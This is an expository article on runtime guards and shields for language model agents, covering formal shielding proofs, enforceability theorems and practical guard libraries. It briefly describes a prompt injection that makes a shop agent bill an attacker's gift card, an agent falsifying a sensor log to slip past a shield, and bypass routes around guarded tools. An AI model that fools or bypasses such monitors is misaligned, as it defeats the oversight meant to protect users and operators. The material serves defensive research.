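# Runtime overrides of language model agents in light of shielded reinforcement learning

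## Agents, guards and overrides: the terms of the problem

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. A runtime override occurs when a mechanism outside the model stops a chosen action before it takes effect or replaces it with another. Developers install such mechanisms because models make mistakes and because outsiders can steer them. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that reads a tool's output in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The agent follows the instruction and bills a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

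Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, have studied this arrangement since 2017 as "shielding". They have proved theorems about safety and about what the overridden program learns. How much of this holds for language model agents depends on the theorems' premises, which require some vocabulary to state.

### The agent loop

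A language model takes in text and produces text. A developer makes it an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a transcript, which contains its instructions, its earlier outputs and the replies of tools. It produces a tool call, a structured line that names a function and gives its arguments. Software runs the function, appends the call and the reply to the transcript, and passes the transcript back to the model. This repeats until the model ends the task or the software stops the loop. Some agents also keep notes or a database, but these affect the model's next output only if software copies them into the transcript.

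The running example is an office assistant with four tools: `read` opens a document, `request_approval` asks a manager to allow a payment, `pay` sends money, and `halt` ends the run. Suppose the assistant is instructed to settle the day's invoices. The model first outputs `read(inbox)`, and the software appends the reply, a florist's invoice for 70 dollars, to the transcript. The model takes the longer transcript as input and outputs `request_approval(florist, 70)`. The manager agrees, the software appends `approved`, and the model then outputs `pay(florist, 70)`.

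The assistant has two rules: it may make no payment without approval, and it may pay out at most 100 dollars a day. An approval covers one payee and any sum up to the approved amount. It counts only if the manager's own system has recorded it, so an email stating that the manager has agreed is not enough. Sankar and colleagues' software likewise accepts a customer's confirmation only from a trusted source, never from the model. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar example, an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under a daily cap for each recipient.

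Both office rules are safety properties, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. If Tuesday's payments reach 130 dollars, the list of those payments proves the breach, and nothing later can undo it. The rule "every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property. The florist may still be paid, however long the wait has been, so no finite record can prove a violation.

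### The same loop in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes the loop more abstractly. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to a policy, a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In a language model agent, the model is the policy, the transcript is its input, and a complete tool call is the action.

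The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for doing so. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever path led there. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

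r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the learner looks for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

In the office, the state would include the unpaid invoices, the approvals on file and the sum paid so far that day. Let the reward be 1 for paying an invoice that the firm owes and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Reading the invoice, requesting approval and paying gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81, while reading the invoice and paying it immediately gives 0.9. So a policy that maximises this return pays without asking the manager, unless something outside the reward prevents it.

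Real agents rarely see the whole state. The transcript holds only what the tools have returned, and the manager may have revoked an approval since then. Qi and colleagues model such cases as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to infer the state from the observations it receives.

Learning algorithms differ in whose actions they can learn from. An on-policy method, such as PPO, learns from actions that the current policy or a very recent version of it chose. An off-policy method, such as DQN or SAC, can also learn from actions that a much older version of the policy, another program or a person chose. Offline learning uses only stored logs. A guard complicates this distinction because, when it replaces an action, the data from the agent's own run include a step that the agent's policy didn't choose.

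Training changes a model's numerical weights. Those weights usually stay fixed while the agent is working, but its behaviour changes from step to step as the transcript grows. An override can therefore influence an agent both through the text it reads at the next step and through the data developers later use to train it.

### Proposed, executed and recorded actions

A step without a guard has only one action, but adding a guard may mean there are three. The proposed action is the one the agent chose, the executed action is the one that happened, and the recorded action is the one that appears in the transcript as the agent's. All three differ if, for example, the assistant outputs `pay(florist, 70)`, the bank transfers 40 dollars and the transcript shows `pay(florist, 50)`. In practice, the recorded action nearly always matches one of the other two.

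Work on shielding has always distinguished the action an agent proposes from the action executed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the learner selects an action, and the environment receives either that action or a safe substitute. Ray likewise distinguishes a stream of proposals from the trace of what the agent's tools then did.

The office rules apply to executed actions rather than attempts. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on runtime checks for agents, explains why. If a monitor counts attempts, enters a permanent violation state at the first forbidden request, and blocks whatever it classes as a violation, it will reject every later request, including harmless ones. In the office, a blocked payment of 70 dollars has spent nothing, so the assistant should still be able to pay an approved bill of 30 dollars that afternoon.

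The recorded action gets little attention in the classical theory, where a policy typically picks its next action from the current state. If the state is correct, a false record of the previous action doesn't affect that choice. A language model picks its next action from a transcript that includes the record, so a false record can affect what it does next.

### Guards and shields

A guard is any mechanism outside the model that can change an agent's action before it takes effect. Examples include a few lines of code that add up the day's payments, a human reviewer who has to click a button, and a judge, which is a fallible classifier that decides whether a proposed action breaks a rule. The judge is often a second language model, and developers use one when the rule is too vague for code, as in "pay no suspicious invoice". A shield is a guard built from a formal rule and a model of the environment,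 with a proof that the rule holds, so the payment code is not a shield until someone supplies that proof.

A guard can also act before the agent chooses, by offering it only the permitted actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in the *Communications of the ACM*, calls this pre-shielding; in post-shielding, the shield corrects the choice afterwards. Pre-shielding leaves nothing to override if the agent can only choose from the list. But a language model can output a call to a tool that is not on its list, so its calls still have to be checked before they reach the tools. In one set of customer-service tests, Sankar and colleagues counted 551 calls that did not fit the agent's tool interface. In nearly all of them, a telecom agent was trying to operate the customer's own device.

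### Kinds of override

An override is a step at which the executed action differs from the proposed one. In a block, the guard executes nothing, and may then end the run or request another proposal from the agent. OpenAI's guardrails library supports both options. By default it rejects the offending call and lets the agent continue, but developers can set it to halt the run instead. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, combines the two. After a block, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes a revised action from the same state. If it runs out of retries before the guard approves an action, the run ends as a failure.

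In a substitution, the guard executes a different action of its own choosing. It might run `request_approval` where the assistant proposed `pay`. Rewriting an argument is the mildest version, since the tool stays the same and only a detail changes. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, where a proposed payment of 70 becomes one of 40. (Their software so far computes such repairs offline, on replayed cases.)

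*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* points out that a replacement action needs its own check. Cutting a 70-dollar payment to 40 dollars satisfies the daily limit, but it would break the approval rule if the manager had approved only a payment of exactly 70 dollars.

Each kind of override can be visible, where the transcript shows that the guard stepped in, or silent, where the transcript presents the guard's action as the agent's own. If the guard silently blocks a proposal and does nothing in its place, the transcript contains no trace of the proposal. The table shows the lines added to the transcript in each case, with the tool call before the arrow and the reply after it. The assistant always proposes `pay(florist, 70)`. In the cases that involve the daily limit, the payment has approval and the assistant has already spent 60 dollars that day.

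| Override | Rule at stake | Visible form | Silent form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and end | Daily limit | `pay(florist, 70)` → `blocked by guard: over daily limit; run ended` | `halt()` → `run ended` |
| Block and ask again | Daily limit | `pay(florist, 70)` → `blocked by guard: over daily limit`, then `read(budget)` → `60 of 100 spent` | `read(budget)` → `60 of 100 spent` |
| Substitution | Approval | `pay(florist, 70)` → `not run; guard ran request_approval(florist, 70) instead: pending` | `request_approval(florist, 70)` → `pending` |
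| Argument rewrite | Daily limit | `pay(florist, 70)` → `guard changed amount to 40; paid 40` | `pay(florist, 40)` → `paid 40` |

The last column doesn't show that a guard intervened. Its entries read as if the assistant itself had chosen to stop, check the budget, ask the manager, or pay the florist a little over half of the bill.

Both forms exist in working software. The *Human-in-the-loop* documentation for LangChain, a popular library for building agents, describes a guard that lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call. After an edit, the model by default receives a note that a reviewer replaced its call, that the record shows the original call rather than the one that ran, and that it should not issue the original again. A bug report from the user lesong36, *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, suggests that an older version behaved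 differently. In that case, the reviewer changed the subject and body of an email, and the transcript showed the edited text as the model's own call, followed by a success message. The agent then proposed the original email again.

Some overrides fall between the two forms. If a developer switches off LangChain's note, the model's original call appears beside the result of a different call, with no explanation. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, the manual for a toolkit built around the company's Claude models, describes a guard that redirects every file the agent writes to a closed-off folder. The tool's reply gives the new location instead of the one Claude requested, so a model can detect the override by comparing the two. The toolkit also lets developers replace a tool's reply before Claude receives it, which would remove that clue.

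### A short history

Guards are much older than language models. In Ray's account of their history, Schneider showed in 2000 that execution monitors, which watch a running program and step in before a forbidden operation, can enforce only safety properties. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can enforce more rules because they can also hold actions back and reinsert them later. Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2015 to compute a shield automatically from a formal rule and attach it to a finished system. Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues, Bloem among them, put such a shield around a program that was still learning. Guards for language models developed separately. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes two early ones, Meta's Llama Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails,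 which both date from 2023 and mostly screened text and steered conversations. Guards for agents that act through tools followed from about 2024. Ramnauth and colleagues complain that this work has often rediscovered ideas that researchers on autonomous systems formalised decades ago.

### Three questions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces its rule if their simplified model of the environment is correct. The daily limit looks like a good candidate for a similar proof, since enforcing it takes little more than addition. A rule against suspicious invoices is harder to guarantee because it depends on a judge, which can make errors.

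Alshiekh and colleagues write that under post-shielding the learner "does not even need to know that it is shielded". LangChain's default note is based on the opposite assumption about language models, that they do need to know. Ray wants anyone who evaluates a guard to report both whether the agent can see the guard's blocks and the results of paired runs with and without the guard, which can reveal a change in behaviour.

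A guard's overrides can change how the agent behaves. Training may reward the agent for an action that the guard chose, a problem that later work calls a modified-action MDP. Even with fixed weights, the agent's next steps depend on what the guard did. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a test in which a guard called AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. The guard also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent did not complete the user's task in any of those runs.

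## How a shield is built and what it proves

Software builds a shield by combining the rule and the model of the environment into a game between the agent and the environment. It finds the positions from which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those positions. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hot water tank, an example small enough to solve by hand.

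The tank holds 100 litres, and an agent sets its inflow valve once a second. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand, and the agent's task is to learn to keep that use low. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds.

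### The rule as an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for two more seconds. The third line likewise requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds.

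Software translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that processes a run one step at a time. Formally, it is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F), with states Q, a start state q₀, a set Σ of possible steps, a transition function δ and a set F of safe states. Each step pairs an action with a label, which is an observation of the environment. A run satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton never leaves F. This works because the rule is a safety property, so the automaton can enter a permanent error state as soon as a violation occurs. Alechina and Logan note in the university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

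The tank's automaton has six safe states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The shield needs this memory because the water level alone doesn't show whether the valve may change its setting.

How much memory a shield needs depends on the rule. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. They study rules about speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. For a rule about the k-th derivative, they prove that the minimum number of positions a shield must store is k.

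### The environment as an automaton

The second input is the abstraction. The real environment may have infinitely many states and unknown probabilities, so the designer first chooses an observer function f, which assigns each real state s a label f(s). For the tank, the label is the water level in whole litres. The abstraction is another automaton, which reads pairs of actions and labels. Every sequence that the real environment can produce must keep this automaton in its safe states, but the automaton may also allow sequences that never happen.

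The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each level from 0 to 99 litres. An open valve may raise the level by up to 2 litres per second, and a closed valve may let it fall by up to 1. If the level jumped by 10 litres in a second, the abstraction would move to its error state, because neither valve setting could cause that.

The abstraction contains no probabilities or rewards, and it leaves out the heater. The agent needs to learn about the heater to save energy, but the rule doesn't mention it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends this kind of pruning because a model that keeps only the features relevant to safety can be far smaller.

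### The safety game

The next step combines the two automata. Each state of the combined automaton pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the abstraction, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 states for the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues add two more, for a total of 602: an error state for all cases in which the rule is broken, and a "paradise state" for all cases in which the environment does something the abstraction excludes.

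The agent and the environment play a game on these states. In Alechina and Logan's version, the agent picks an action a, the environment returns a label l, and the game moves from its current state g to δ(g, a, l). The agent loses if the game ever reaches the error state. The environment may return any label that the abstraction allows, however unlikely. Treating even an ordinary water tank as an opponent in this way gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities.

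A state is winning if the agent can avoid the error state forever from there, whatever the environment does. The set of these states is the winning region, W. Software finds it by elimination. It starts with W₀, the set of all states except the error state, and repeatedly computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ | some action a has δ(g, a, l) ∈ Wᵢ for every label l}.

Each pass removes from the set any state in which every action allows at least one environment response that leads outside the set. The set can only shrink, so the passes eventually stop changing it, and the remaining states form W. The computation grows linearly with the size of the game.

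Alechina and Logan illustrate this with three states, 0, 1 and 2, where state 2 breaks the rule and the agent can `stay` or `go`. In state 1, the environment can move to 2 whichever action the agent takes, so the first pass removes state 1. In state 0, the agent can stay where it is, so the winning region is {0} and the only safe action there is `stay`. Going from 0 to 1 doesn't break the rule, but from 1 the agent can't prevent a violation.

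### Why the valve must stay shut above 93 litres

Suppose the tank contains 94 litres, the valve has been closed for a minute, and the agent proposes to open it. The level will be at most 96 after one second, so a guard that checks only the next step would allow this. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds. The level may reach 98 after the first of these. Keeping the valve open for the last second may then raise the level to 100, which would break the rule, and closing it a second early certainly breaks the rule.

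The mistake was to open the valve at 94 litres, when the tank still had room for 6 more. From 93 litres, the same worst case ends at 99, which is allowed, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres.

The elimination finds these limits automatically. Among the states with levels from 1 to 99, the first pass removes six. In four of them the valve has been open for one or two seconds at a level of 98 or 99, and in the other two it has been closed for one or two seconds at a level of 1. The second pass removes three more. In two of them the valve has been open for one second at a level of 96 or 97, and in the third it has been closed for one second at a level of 2. A third pass removes none. The table shows the result.

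| Valve has been | Winning levels | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| closed for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | `open` up to 93; `close` from 2 |
| open for 1 second | 1–95 | `open` |
| open for 2 seconds | 1–97 | `open` |
| open for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | `open` up to 97; `close` from 4 |
| closed for 1 second | 3–99 | `close` |
| closed for 2 seconds | 2–99 | `close` |

The state with the valve closed at 94 litres is still a winning state, because the agent can leave the valve closed. Only opening it is unsafe. In some runs, opening it would do no harm, since the outflow may match the inflow and keep the level steady. But the shield has to decide before anyone knows how much water will flow.

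Looking ahead doesn't always make a difference. If the office assistant's only rule is to pay out at most 100 dollars a day, it can always call `halt`, which spends nothing. Every state in which the limit is unbroken is then winning, so checking one payment at a time is enough. Suppose the firm also requires an approved rent payment of 50 dollars to go out by five o'clock, and at noon the assistant proposes to pay the florist 70 dollars. A check of that payment alone would allow it because it is within the limit, but a shield would block it because it would leave only 30 dollars for the rent.

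### Reading the shield from the game

Once the software knows W, the shield itself is a lookup. A pre-shield gives the agent every action that is certain to stay in the winning region:

pre(g) = {a ∈ A | δ(g, a, l) ∈ W for every label l}

A post-shield takes the agent's proposal a and returns the action to execute:

post(g, a) = a, if a ∈ pre(g)
post(g, a) = a′, otherwise, where a′ is a fixed action in pre(g)

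Alshiekh and colleagues' formal definition of these functions is slightly different because the environment moves first in each round. The functions therefore also take the current label as input, and the pre-shield returns {a ∈ A | δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}. They computed the tank's post-shield in less than a second.

Both designs accept the same actions, but a post-shield also has to choose a replacement when the agent's preferred action is unsafe. The basic construction allows any safe replacement, as long as it is always the same one in the same situation. The choice hardly matters for the tank, which has only two actions, but it can matter a lot when there are more. The software library described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user supply any function that returns a safe replacement. The function might return a fixed action such as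 braking or doing nothing, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent's own estimates rate highest.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent submits a ranking (a₁, …, aₖ) instead of a single action, and the shield executes the first safe action in it. The shield picks an action that the agent didn't list only if every listed action is unsafe. If the office assistant ranked `pay(florist, 70)` above `request_approval(florist, 70)`, a shield for the approval rule would skip the payment and send the request, which was the agent's own second choice.

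After each step, the post-shield updates its game state with the executed action, not the proposed one. If it rejects a proposal to open the valve, the three-second clock therefore doesn't start.

### The proof that the rule holds

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run of the agent, the shield and the environment together breaks the rule, and that the shield always has an action available. The proof is by induction over the steps of the run.

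1. The game starts in a state in W.
2. In every state in W, at least one action leads back into W whatever the environment answers. Otherwise the elimination would have removed the state. So the shield always has an action to offer or execute.
3. The executed action is one of these, whatever the agent proposed.
4. The environment answers, and the shield receives the correct label. The shield's game state therefore matches what has happened, and it is again in W. Steps 2 to 4 now repeat.
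5. The game never leaves W, so it never reaches the error state. The rule could then be broken only if the game had already moved to the paradise state, which means the environment had done something the abstraction excludes. A sound abstraction excludes nothing that can happen, so the rule holds.

The agent can't lose from the paradise state, so the shield allows every action there. If a burst pipe drained 5 litres from the tank in one second, the shield would stop protecting the tank at the moment of the accident. Alechina and Logan call it a "debatable choice" to count such states as safe. But counting them as losses would be worse, because the environment could then win any game immediately by giving an impossible label, and W would be empty. A designer could instead forbid impossible labels in the game, but would then have to decide separately what the shield does if one arrives. *Shields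 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking a vehicle or landing a drone.

### The proof that the shield interferes as little as possible

A shield can easily ensure safety by allowing an agent only to halt, but such a shield is "safe and useless", as Baheri and Wei point out in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026). This is why Bloem and colleagues' original proposal, *Shield Synthesis* (2015), required minimum interference as well as correctness.

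A strategy here gives the set of allowed actions for each state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, explains that any winning strategy yields a correct post-shield once the designer chooses what replaces each blocked action. To interfere as little as possible, the shield needs the most permissive winning strategy, which always exists in a safety game the agent can win. If two actions are each certain to stay in W, allowing both creates no new danger, so the shield can allow all such actions.

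No correct shield could allow more actions than this one. If the shield withholds an action a, the environment has a response to a that takes the game out of W. From there, the environment can force a violation using only responses that the abstraction allows. The violation comes after finitely many steps because the rule is a safety property.

Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits the same abstraction and everything observed so far, but chooses uniformly at random among the possibilities the abstraction allows. Each of the finitely many responses that lead to the violation then has a positive probability, so the whole sequence does too. Allowing a in this environment would create a nonzero chance of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that has to be correct in every environment that fits the abstraction must therefore withhold a as well.

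The result is relative to the abstraction, the model from which the shield is computed. Suppose the tank's pump never delivers more than 1 litre per second. Opening the valve at 96 litres would then be harmless, since the level could reach only 99. A shield computed for inflows of up to 2 litres per second still forbids it. A more accurate model would remove this override, but any shield that guarantees safety under the old model must keep it.

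Minimum interference also concerns only which proposals the shield lets through. It doesn't guarantee good replacements for the others or few overrides over a whole run, since a poor replacement may lead the agent into situations where its next proposals are unsafe too.

### The premises

The safety proof depends on five conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues state some of them as assumptions and build the others into their definitions.

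1. True labels: the shield receives a correct description of everything relevant to the rule, in time to act on it.
2. Finite actions: the agent chooses from a finite set, so that the software can check every action in every state.
3. A sound abstraction: the model includes everything that the environment can do in response to each action.
4. A safe action in every reachable state: the shield always has something harmless to execute.
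5. No bypass: nothing the agent does can affect the environment without passing through the shield.

The proof's first premise is that sensors and records are accurate and up to date. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that keeps a vehicle out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly. Labels can also be correct but late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) tests a robot that must not collide with a child in a simulated grid. When observations are delayed, the shield has to keep the robot further from the child's last known position, because the child may have moved since. This preserves safety but gives the robot less freedom, and the computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the delay.

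The tank meets the requirement of finite actions because it has only two, `open` and `close`. A payment tool takes a payee and an amount, so it has far more possible calls than a table can list. Ray lists such unbounded data as one of the main differences between tool-using agents and the usual setting for shields. A designer can group calls into a finite number of classes, for example by whether the amount fits into the remaining budget, but all calls in a class must then have the same consequences for the rule.

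A sound abstraction can include behavior that never occurs, but it must not omit any that does. Baheri and Wei apply the same rule to their lists of possible tool results, where adding a result that never occurs reduces precision and omitting one that does occur invalidates the guarantee. Building such a model is also the main practical obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer's library automatically computes the shield and connects it to common training software, but the user usually still has to supply the model. The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. An error in this function has the same effect as a false label, because the shield then looks up the wrong state.

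The fourth premise holds throughout the run if the starting state is in W, because each safe action leads to another state with a safe action. If the starting state is not in W, no shield exists for that rule and model. For example, the tank starts outside W if it holds 1 litre and its valve closed a second ago, because the valve must stay shut for two more seconds and the tank may run dry in the first of them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends relaxing the safety requirement in such cases, which can mean accepting a small probability of a violation. Baheri and Wei instead assume that the agent can always halt and hand control to a person, and that halting is harmless. That assumption is usually reasonable for an assistant that pays invoices, but it would be wrong for a tank that is about to run dry.

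The last premise, that the environment receives only the actions the shield lets through, can fail even if the shield works perfectly. If the agent could open a second inflow pipe that no shield supervised, the valve's shield would be worthless. The office has the same weakness if the assistant can reach the bank's website through a browser tool while the shield checks only `pay`. Alshiekh and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, where the premise is easy to satisfy.

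### Why the agent doesn't matter to the safety proof

None of the five steps of the safety proof depends on how the agent chooses its proposals. Step 3 covers every possible proposal, because the shield passes safe ones and replaces unsafe ones. The agent may be well trained, untrained, random or hostile, and it may change its policy during the run or base its choices on the complete history.

Baheri and Wei make this explicit for language models. Their controller is any rule that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far. It may use the entire transcript, change over time and choose at random. Their bound on the risk of harm holds for every such controller, as long as the shield permits each action the controller executes. They don't claim that this part of their result is new, since shielding provides it by construction.

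The proof therefore holds whether or not the agent knows about the shield, so it covers silent and visible overrides alike. An agent that has read about the shield in its transcript may propose different actions from one that hasn't, but the rule holds for both. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner can observe the shield's state, but they use this assumption to show that learning converges, not that the rule holds.

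Pranger and Könighofer note that pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that chooses only from the list of actions it receives, while post-shielding works with any algorithm.

Knowing about the shield can still help an agent break one of the proof's premises. Suppose the agent that controls the valve can also write to the level sensor's log, from which the shield takes its labels. If the agent knows this, it can log 50 litres when the tank holds 98, and the shield will let it open the valve. The proof covers any proposal the agent makes about the valve, but only if the labels are true. The designer has to protect the sensor and close any bypass separately, taking the agent's abilities into account.

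## Guarantees that carry over to tool-using language models

The water tank's shield needed a finite list of actions and a complete model of what the environment can do, but an office assistant has neither. Two results from 2026 give guarantees under weaker conditions. Ray considers rules about the agent's own actions, so the guard needs almost no model of the environment. Baheri and Wei keep a small model, estimate its probabilities from the agent's logs, and accept a limited risk of harm.

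### What a guard can enforce exactly

In Ray's setting, a rule is a set P of permitted infinite sequences of actions. Before each action takes effect, the guard receives the history of executed actions, the newly proposed action and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as "Has the manager's system recorded an approval for this payment?" The guard then allows the proposed action, blocks it or substitutes another. The theorem assumes that the answers are always correct, and Ray treats fallible judges separately.

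Ray's definition of enforcement has two parts:

- A guard is sound if the executed actions never contain a violation, whatever the agent proposes.
- A guard is transparent if it executes every proposal unchanged, at the step where the agent makes it, whenever the agent's whole sequence of proposals complies with the rule.

To enforce a rule, a guard must be both sound and transparent. A guard that blocks everything is sound but not transparent, and the reverse is true of one that allows everything.

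The theorem covers every rule that at least one sequence satisfies. A guard can enforce such a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the guard's automaton recognises the permitted histories, which are the finite sequences without a violation. The automaton may have finitely many control states, a fixed number of registers that store data such as a name, and a counter for each key, for example to track the total paid to each supplier. Enforcing the office's daily limit requires only a running total for each day.

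Unlike the tank's shield, this guard never needs lookahead, because Ray assumes that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world and so can't break the rule.

The simplification excludes rules that the agent can break by doing nothing, such as the five o'clock deadline for the rent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, studies a more general setting in which the guard can observe some actions, such as the passage of time, but not prevent them. It gives exact conditions for enforcement in that setting.

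### Why the rule must be a safety property

One half of the proof constructs the guard, which runs the automaton alongside the agent. If a proposal would take the automaton into a violation, the guard blocks it and leaves the automaton's state unchanged. Otherwise, the guard executes the proposal and updates the automaton. The executed actions never contain a violation, so the guard is sound. The guard never blocks an agent whose proposals all comply, so it is also transparent.

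The other half shows that no guard can do this for a rule that isn't a safety property. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually confirmed". Suppose the office assistant has a `confirm` tool, but it pays the florist and then reads documents forever. The run breaks the rule, although no finite part of it proves the violation.

1. The assistant proposes `pay`. This could be the start of a compliant run in which `confirm` comes next, so transparency forces the guard to execute the payment.
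2. The assistant proposes `read`. The run could still comply, with `confirm` as the third action, so the guard must allow this too.
3. The same holds after a thousand reads. The guard sees the same history and the same proposal as it would in a compliant run, so it has to give the same answer.
4. The guard therefore executes the whole sequence, which breaks the rule. It is transparent but not sound.

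This argument applies to every rule that isn't a safety property, because some forbidden sequence looks compliant at every finite point. It also applies to randomized guards. To be transparent, a randomized guard must allow each compliant proposal with probability one, so it also executes the forbidden sequence with probability one.

It remains to show that the automaton recognises the permitted histories. Ray obtains the recogniser from the guard by feeding it a finite sequence of proposals and rejecting the sequence at the first proposal the guard doesn't allow. Transparency ensures that this test accepts every permitted history, and soundness ensures that it rejects all others.

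### What substitution and delay add

A guard that can substitute actions can't enforce any more rules than one that can only block them. The argument about `pay` and `read` relies only on the requirement that the guard leave compliant proposals alone, which rules out replacing them as well as blocking them. When a proposal would break a safety property, blocking it already prevents the violation. In a footnote to *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider similarly wrote of execution monitors that substituting an acceptable step is "not materially different" from ending the program.

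A substitution can still be more useful to the user than a block. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that their guard had denied because of a wrong argument value. For 88 of them, their software found a changed call and a proof that the policy permits it, usually within 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received the repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted.

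Delay, however, enlarges the class. An edit automaton can hold `pay` back until the agent proposes `confirm`, then execute both. If no confirmation comes, the money never leaves the account. Ray attributes the difference to the fact that a completed payment is irreversible. But the definition of transparency matters just as much, because it requires compliant actions to take effect immediately. This is reasonable for a language model agent, which usually waits for a tool's reply before it chooses its next call. If the guard held the payment back, it would have to leave the model without a result or return a fabricated one.

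Some software recovers a little of this delay by trying actions out first. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from Google DeepMind that runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system. The guard records what the command does and changes the real files only if the policy permits everything the command did. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then proposes the same upload again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because it has tracked the confidential data into the report.

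Sistla and colleagues tested one policy on two sets of recorded coding tasks. It stopped every attack whose effects Tether could trace, and raised false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The tests excluded attacks through services that Tether doesn't trace, such as databases, and attacks that break no rule about data flow. Tether's trial run covers only one command at a time, so Tether could not hold back a payment until a later command confirms it.

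### Checking the rules before anyone uses them

A company with hundreds of rules may want software to check them in advance, for example to find rules that can never block anything, which are probably mistakes. Ray proves that no program can do this for all rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. With two such counters, a rule can imitate any computer program and report a violation when that program finishes. A perfect rule checker could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which is the halting problem and has no general solution.

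Such a rule is still straightforward to enforce, because the guard has to compute only one step at a time, but predicting the rule's effects over all possible runs is difficult.

Ray also identifies a class of rules that software can always check. In this class, counters only go up, and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, never with each other. Once the office has paid out more than 100 dollars, for example, the exact total no longer matters to the daily limit, so a checker needs to consider only finitely many totals. If each supplier has a separate limit and all the limits work alike, checking one supplier is enough. The check's memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, though the check may take a long time.

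The class includes spending limits per recipient and rules such as "log in before opening any record" and "send nothing after the user withdraws access". Daily limits qualify if a trusted clock attaches the date to each payment. A limit that refunds can replenish does not qualify, because its counter can go down as well as up. A rule that the assistant may never pay out more than it has received does not qualify either, because it compares two running totals. Software may still be able to check a particular rule of either kind, but Ray's theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

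### How many real rules qualify

The theorem is useful only if the rules that companies care about have reliable predicates. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of these 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. A language model generated the medical requirements, so they may differ from what a hospital would write.

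The remaining requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't easily determine what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that a company could make this rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". But that would change the rule and frustrate customers who phrase their request differently.

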